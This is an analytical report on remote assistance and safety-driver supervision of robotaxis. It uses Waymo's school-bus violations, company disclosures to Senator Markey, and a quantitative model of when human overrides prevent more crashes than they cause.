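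The violations continued. In an email a week later (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025), NHTSA official Topka cited 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and asked whether Waymo had stopped driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. The district had asked Waymo to stop during those hours, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. By late January 2026, the district had recorded at least two dozen violations, including at least four after the update. The NTSB is also investigating a violation from March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

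On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations suggests an improvement, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

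NHTSA hasn't said how many of the later violations followed a remote assistant's answer. If many did, Waymo needs to change the questions assistants get, their training or the checks on their answers. If few did, the update probably failed to fix the software.

Waymo says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do, citing more than 10,000 violations a year by people in the Austin district. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is ten times worse than that of human drivers.

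Whether Waymo did better than human drivers depends on how often each group meets a stopped bus. Its two dozen violations in about half a school year are roughly 0.5% of the 5,000 that people would commit in that time. Waymo did better if its cars made up more than about 0.5% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If they made up only 0.05%, Koopman's estimate is about right. Neither side has published the actual share.

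### What companies disclose about their remote staff

Waymo told Markey that it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Half of its assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines, but only those in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. The table combines the companies' letters with the answers they later gave to Markey's office.

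| Company | Where remote staff work | Typical one-way delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from U.S. centers, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Not given (333 ms at worst) | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms (500 ms at worst) | No |
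| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |

Markey's office objects that overseas staff add delay and don't need an American driver's license. The extra 100 milliseconds matter little when an answer takes seconds. The license is a more reasonable concern, because an assistant has to know local rules to judge a bus or a flagger. Waymo says it teaches its overseas staff those rules. There is no published evidence that overseas staff make more mistakes than American staff, and the one documented wrong answer came from an assistant in Michigan.

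None of the seven companies disclosed how often their vehicles request help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it was not material to judging the automated driving system. The second argument has some merit, since a car that requests help often may simply be cautious. Markey also asked what proportion of requests leads a person to change the car's plan, which would show more clearly how much the cars depend on remote staff. Waymo withheld that too, though it said requests per mile have fallen.

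Staffing gives only a rough idea of how often remote assistants answer questions. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, they could answer one question every 2.8 miles. If each answer took a minute and they were busy half the time, they would answer one every 11 miles. The true rate could be much lower if Waymo keeps spare staff for busy periods.

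Motional disclosed that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars get around unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had fallen to about 6% by 2026 because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Motional gave only percentages, so its disclosure doesn't show how far the total number of interactions fell.

### When many cars ask at once

In December 2025, a major power failure knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis stopped and blocked other cars (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

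A power cut can overwhelm remote staff because every car in the area encounters the same unfamiliar scene at the same time. Requests for help are normally spread out because their causes, such as a mattress in the road or a parade, are unrelated.

Suppose that 1,000 cars are driving in a city without power. Each reaches a dark traffic light after two minutes of driving and asks for help, and each answer takes 30 seconds of an assistant's time. Seventy assistants can give 140 answers a minute. The average time from one answer to the next for each car is the number of cars divided by the number of answers per minute:

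1,000 / 140 = 7.1 minutes

The car drives for two of those minutes, so it stops for about five minutes at every light. All 70 assistants would be busy with this one city, leaving nobody for cars elsewhere.

| Staff and rule for asking | Time stopped for each question |
|---|---|
| 70 assistants, cars ask at every dark light | 5.1 minutes |
| 140 assistants, cars ask at every dark light | 1.6 minutes |
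| 70 assistants, cars ask at one dark light in ten | About 30 seconds |

In this example, teaching the cars to handle most dark traffic lights by themselves works better than doubling the staff. But a person then no longer checks the other nine lights, so the cars have to be good at treating a dark light as a stop sign.

Floods, wildfires and large evacuations could cause similar surges. A stopped car also does the most harm at these times, because emergency vehicles need the road. Assistants under pressure to clear a queue may make more mistakes, and a damaged phone network could slow their answers further. A company with enough staff for an average day may therefore have far too few in an emergency.

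Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected trips, which helps with rush hour but not with an unexpected blackout. It can also move work to another center if one loses power, though this doesn't reduce the number of requests from its cars. Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary, which should work if it acts before the cars are stuck in traffic.

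### How remote staff help

Remote assistance is most useful when the car has stopped and the assistant has time to think. In Motional's example, a car stops in a crowded pickup area and an assistant suggests two lane changes to get around the blockage. If the assistant takes ten seconds to decide, the trip takes ten seconds longer. Without remote help, the car might block a lane until an employee drives there.

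Staff can also do things after a crash that the ADS can't. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the car stopped in the traffic lane. According to the NTSB, an assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. Waymo's emergency team also speaks to passengers and the police and arranges towing. A driver or passenger normally does these jobs, but an empty car has nobody inside to do them.

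Remote staff could have prevented some of the harm in the 2023 Cruise crash if Cruise had made the car stay still until a person had checked underneath it. A person who sees the images only after the car has started to pull over can't undo the injury. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after detecting a collision whether or not a person has confirmed the collision, so they depend on the ADS to recognize when moving would be dangerous.

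Crash reports cover the harm that remote staff cause but rarely these benefits, so they make remote staff, like safety drivers, look worse than they are.

### Measuring the net effect

Companies already record much of what researchers would need. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, and Motional keeps records of its own. For each request, outside researchers would need:

- the question, the answer and the images that the assistant saw
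- how long the car waited, and where
- what the car did next, and what it would have done without the answer
- any crash, traffic violation or blocked emergency vehicle that followed

Researchers could use simulation to estimate what the car would have done alone, as Schwall and colleagues did for safety drivers, then compare the errors that remote assistants prevented with those they caused. Remote driving would need its own crash rate, because a high rate over a few thousand slow miles would barely change the rate for the whole fleet.

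Remote assistants' wrong answers are much easier to measure than deaths. If assistants answered one question in 1,000 wrongly, reviewers would need to check about 96,000 answers to measure the rate to within 20%. If Waymo's assistants gave one answer for every 50 miles the fleet drove, they would give that many in less than two weeks. Reviewers could check the answers to a random sample of routine questions and to every question about school buses, emergency scenes and people in the road.

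### What regulators require

The United States has no federal standards for remote operations, according to Markey's report. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, but not the number of requests for remote help or wrong answers from assistants. They set their own limits on delay, working hours and the number of cars per assistant. For example, Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break every 75 minutes.

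Some rules apply to particular companies or states. Zoox operates under a federal exemption that expressly allows remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. Zoox also cites a California regulation on training for remote staff. Nuro says California's DMV reviews the company's remote assistants who work in the state and adds them to Nuro's permits.

In 2025, Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to check whether it followed the industry's voluntary best practice for remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centers and confirmed that the company's policies and practices complied. This is useful evidence that the staff advise and don't drive, but Waymo's account of the audit doesn't include the rate of wrong answers, and the error in Austin happened after the audit.

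In March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote staff. He also announced a bill that would set standards for the staff's location, qualifications and connection delays and require more reporting, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The reporting would be the most useful part, because nobody yet has the data to determine what delay is too long for remote assistance or how many cars one person can safely support. NHTSA's inquiry into the school-bus recall could provide some of that data sooner, because the agency has to find out what caused the violations after the update.

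## When does an override remove more risk than it adds?

Safety drivers and remote staff can both prevent crashes and cause them. A simple model shows how the balance depends on four quantities:

- **f** is the number of crashes the ADS would have per million miles if nobody could intervene.
- **c** is the chance that the supervisor prevents one of those crashes.
- **u** is the number of unneeded overrides per million miles, in which the ADS would have coped by itself.
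- **h** is the chance that an unneeded override causes a crash.

The crash rate with a supervisor is then:

f(1 − c) + uh

Supervision helps only if the supervisor prevents more crashes (fc) than they cause (uh). In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a similar test for deciding whether a person or a machine should respond. It weighs how often failures occur, how often each misses them or raises false alarms, and how serious those errors are.

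The table applies the model to two invented systems.

| System | f | c | u | h | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused | Rate with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immature | 4 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Mature | 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Supervision cuts the immature system's crash rate from 4 to 2.5 but raises the mature system's from 0.5 to 0.9. Even a supervisor who caught every failure of the mature system would leave its crash rate at 0.5, because unneeded overrides would cause as many crashes as the supervisor prevented.

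A supervisor can make many unneeded overrides and still prevent more crashes than those overrides cause. If one in 200 unneeded overrides causes a crash, the supervisor breaks even at 200 for each crash prevented. At that rate, the immature system's supervisor reduces crashes overall, with 50 unneeded overrides for each crash prevented, while the mature system's supervisor increases them, with 1,000.

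Crashes also differ in severity. If a prevented crash would have done w times as much harm, on average, as a crash that an override causes, supervision reduces total harm when fcw is greater than uh. For the mature system, w would have to be more than five. This is possible if supervisors mostly prevent head-on collisions and cause scrapes, but the 2018 crash in which a Waymo test driver hit a motorcyclist shows that an override can also cause serious harm.

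The model uses the same f with and without a supervisor. In practice, a company may build a weaker system because someone is watching it, as Uber did.

### Which of the four quantities have researchers measured?

| Quantity | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| f | Measured for Waymo's driverless cars: 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles |
| c | Estimated once: at least 0.59 in Waymo's simulation of its 2019 takeovers |
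| u | Not measured: Waymo's operators took over more than 4,700 times per million miles in 2019, but mostly for reasons unrelated to safety |
| h | Not measured: at most one contact per 1,500 takeovers in 2019 |

The last three rows come from figures that Schwall and colleagues published. Operators reduced contacts by 59%, so c is 0.59 if no takeover caused a contact. If some did, the cars alone would have had fewer contacts, and c would be higher. The limit on h assumes the worst case, in which takeovers caused all 19 contacts that happened with an operator on board.

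We can't tell from these figures whether a safety driver would make Waymo's current cars safer. If c were 0.5, a driver would prevent 0.64 police-reportable crashes per million miles. At the 2019 rate of takeovers, supervision would cause more of these crashes than it prevented if more than one takeover in about 7,300 caused one. The 2019 limit of one in 1,500 covers every contact, most of them too minor to report, so the true rate of reportable crashes per takeover could be above or below one in 7,300.

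### Why c may fall as the system improves

A supervisor of a reliable system gets less practice and tends to pay less attention. The kinds of crash that remain may also be harder to prevent. In Waymo's 2019 data, operators avoided at most two of 15 rear-end contacts but at least 25 of 31 other contacts, because a supervisor can do little about a driver approaching from behind. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. If operators were as successful with each kind as they were in 2019, c, the share of crashes they prevent, would be about 0.47 for an even mix of rear-end and other crashes, even if their attention had not declined.

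People also miss a larger share of hazards simply because hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalyzed five experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second and decided whether each contained a hazard that required an immediate response. Most of the experiments compared sessions in which half the clips contained a hazard with sessions in which only 4% did. Even for the most dangerous quarter of the hazards, the miss rate at least doubled when hazards were rare. In one experiment, warning half the participants about this tendency beforehand made no difference.

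The result for the most dangerous hazards was statistically clear in only one of the five experiments. Judging a very short clip is also different from watching a car for hours. But the failures of a good level 4 system are far rarer than 4%, and *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) notes that these effects tend to be larger when hazards are rarer.

### Missing failures or intervening without need

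*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity (d′), or how well someone can tell a real signal from noise, and the response criterion, or how readily they decide that a signal is present. A supervisor with a given sensitivity can catch more failures only by acting on weaker evidence, which also leads to more unneeded overrides.

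Suppose the car does something that might be a mistake, such as braking late for a stopped truck, 10,000 times per million miles. Each time, the supervisor sees some evidence that the car is failing. The strength of this evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one and a mean of zero when the car is fine, or three when it is failing (d′ = 3). The supervisor overrides whenever the strength exceeds a threshold t. The supervisor therefore catches a share 1 − Φ(t − 3) of failures and overrides in a share 1 − Φ(t) of harmless moments, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

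The table assumes that every failure would cause a crash, that the supervisor always prevents the crash after catching the failure, and that h is 0.005.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Unneeded overrides per million miles | Crash rate if f = 4 | Crash rate if f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 228 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 69% | 62 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 50% | 13 | 2.1 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.42 |

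A supervisor with a threshold of 2 cuts the immature system's crash rate by more than half but more than doubles the mature system's. At the best threshold for each system, the supervisor catches 74% of the immature system's failures but only 49% of the mature system's, because a lower threshold would produce too many unneeded overrides of the mature system. With a sensitivity of 2, even the best supervisor of the mature system would catch only about one failure in ten.

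In this model, a supervisor who always used the best threshold for intervening could not make the car less safe, because one option is a threshold so high that they never intervene. Supervision adds risk when people intervene too readily for the system they are watching.

Baggage-screening research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that when targets become rare, people report a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. If supervisors do the same, u will fall along with c, and the first table's assumption that u stays at 100 for the mature system is too pessimistic. With c at 0.2, supervising that system would break even at 20 unneeded overrides per million miles.

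An employer may prevent this adjustment by telling safety drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. That rule is sensible for a prototype but could become harmful as the software improves.

Training has a similar trade-off. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Staging failures for safety drivers might therefore raise both c and u.

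A supervisor who detects a failure may still not prevent the crash. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring from intervention, which requires the opportunity and ability to change what the system does. If a supervisor notices 70% of failures and avoids a crash in 70% of those cases, the supervisor avoids a crash in only 49% of all failures (c = 0.49). Waiting gives the supervisor better evidence but less time to act. Jones describes the same trade-off for collision warnings in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. Earlier alerts give drivers more time but are more often unnecessary.

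### Experiments that combine people and AI

Research on other tasks also suggests that adding a person can make a good system worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from 74 papers that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative g means the combination did worse.

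| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In one of the papers, adding people to an AI improved accuracy on one task and reduced it on another. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the combination 69%, so for every 100 reviews, people introduced four more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to overrule it.

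A larger analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar loss across 420 papers, mostly newer experiments with generative AI. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI working alone, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the exact figure may be wrong.

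Waymo's cars already crash less often than people, so these results suggest that a supervisor would make them worse. But most of the experiments tested decisions that differ from driving in several ways:

- The researchers presented each case and asked for an answer, and in over 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A safety driver must first notice that there is a decision to make, often within seconds.
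- The AI in the examples was wrong about a quarter of the time, while a good ADS may go many thousands of miles between serious errors.
- Overruling correct advice produces one wrong answer, but taking the wheel can create a new danger for other people on the road.
- Most of the experiments counted all errors equally, but a few driving errors do most of the harm.

The first three differences suggest that supervising a car is harder or riskier than reviewing an AI's answers. The last favors supervision. Vaccaro and colleagues recognize that it may be worth including people who lower average performance if they prevent rare but very serious errors. The meta-analysis therefore gives good reason to test whether supervisors help, but it is not evidence of how they affect crash rates.

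The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) found that only ten of the 74 studies told participants whether their answers had been right. The average effect of combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, but the difference could be due to chance.

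### A supervisor who can only request a stop

One way to reduce h is to replace the supervisor's control of the steering wheel and pedals with a button that signals the ADS to stop safely. A supervisor with only this button couldn't have steered into the motorcyclist's lane. The ADS would keep monitoring the traffic while it stopped.

The button reduces c too, because some crashes can only be avoided by steering. In Waymo's simulated head-on collision, the car braked to a stop and the wrong-way driver still hit it. Stopping is also little help if the ADS hasn't detected the hazard and takes several seconds to look for a place to pull over. An emergency version of the button would have to brake immediately, which would increase the risk of a rear-end crash.

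If the button lowered c for the mature system from 0.2 to 0.1 and u stayed at 100, supervision would help only if fewer than one unneeded stop in 2,000 caused a crash. That rate seems easier to achieve on a quiet street than in a freeway lane. People may also press a button more readily than grab a steering wheel, which would raise u. The claim that supervision makes a car less safe is therefore weaker for this design, but could still be true on fast roads.

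### Advice that the car can refuse

At most companies, remote assistants already make suggestions that the ADS can reject. If the ADS rejected a share r of the suggestions that would cause a crash, the harm from unneeded interventions would fall from uh to uh(1 − r). With the mature system's other figures unchanged, advice would remove more risk than it adds if r were above 80%.

A company can also limit what the supervisor can suggest. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites research in which people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they could choose only from options the system proposed. A car could offer the supervisor three paths it has already checked for obstacles. This would make dangerous steering less likely, but it wouldn't help if the right path was missing from the list.

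Advice is most dangerous when the ADS can't check it, as the school-bus error in Austin suggests. But an assistant who only answers questions has few chances to intervene unnecessarily. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, though this doesn't prove that dividing the work was the cause. The claim that supervision adds risk applies to this design only if wrong answers get past the car's checks often enough to cause more crashes than good answers prevent.

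### Reviewing events afterward

People can also supervise a car without any power to override it. Reviewers study its near misses and hard braking after a trip, and engineers then correct the software. The reviewers can't cause or prevent a crash during the trip, so both uh and fc are zero. The correction lowers f on later trips in every car that gets it.

Waymo already reviews takeovers in simulation. It uses any problems it finds to improve the software, and adds each event to a library for testing future versions. If such reviews eliminated a tenth of the mature system's crashes, the crash rate would fall from 0.5 to 0.45, while supervision with full control would raise it to 0.9.

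Review can't protect people injured by a fault before anyone notices it, and a correction may introduce a new fault. An immature system therefore still needs someone who can intervene. For a mature system, the claim that supervision degrades safety applies to review only if the corrections make the software worse.

The simulations could also help safety drivers. A driver who takes over never sees what the car would have done, and so can't learn which overrides were unnecessary. Showing drivers the simulated outcome would give them the kind of feedback that most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis lacked. But it could also make them more hesitant to intervene when they should. In the experiments that Song and Wolfe reanalyzed, rarity had a smaller effect on drivers who received no feedback.

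### Automation that guards a human driver

Toyota has proposed having the automated system supervise the human driver, instead of the reverse. In IEEE Spectrum's *Gill Pratt of Toyota*, Pratt, who led the company's self-driving research, describes such a system, called Guardian, which warns or nudges the driver and takes over briefly if the danger is serious. He argues that the technology behind level 4 cars can save lives this way, so safety alone is not a reason to replace human drivers.

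In the model, f becomes the human crash rate and c the chance that the automation prevents a crash. Unlike a human supervisor's c, this one shouldn't fall just because dangers are rare. But f is much higher for human drivers than for Waymo's cars. On the IIHS researchers' figures, Guardian would have to prevent 68% of human drivers' police-reportable crashes, without causing any, to match Waymo. Drivers might also become less careful with the system there, which would raise f.

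Automatic emergency braking, a much simpler guard than Guardian, is associated with fewer crashes. The evidence for Guardian is weaker because it is a prediction about one crash rather than a measured reduction. Toyota Research Institute (2019) reconstructed a three-car crash on a California interstate and said it believed that a future Guardian could have prevented it or made it less severe.

Guardian would also face the trade-off between misses and false alarms. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) pointed out that because collisions are rare, most alarms from even a sensitive and accurate warning system will be false. Drivers dislike false warnings and may start to ignore them. A system that brakes by itself doesn't depend on the driver's response, but each false alarm can cause a rear-end crash.

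A person using Guardian is driving rather than supervising, so Guardian doesn't contradict the claim that human supervision can make a level 4 car less safe. But the same kind of automation could also check an ADS, and Pratt (2019) wrote that Guardian could run alongside a level 4 or 5 system for this purpose. In Volvo's simulations of the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Volvo's emergency braking usually avoided the pedestrian, which supports this idea. An automated check would need sensors or software different enough from the main system's that the two didn't miss the same hazards, and a rule for which one controls the brakes when their outputs conflict.
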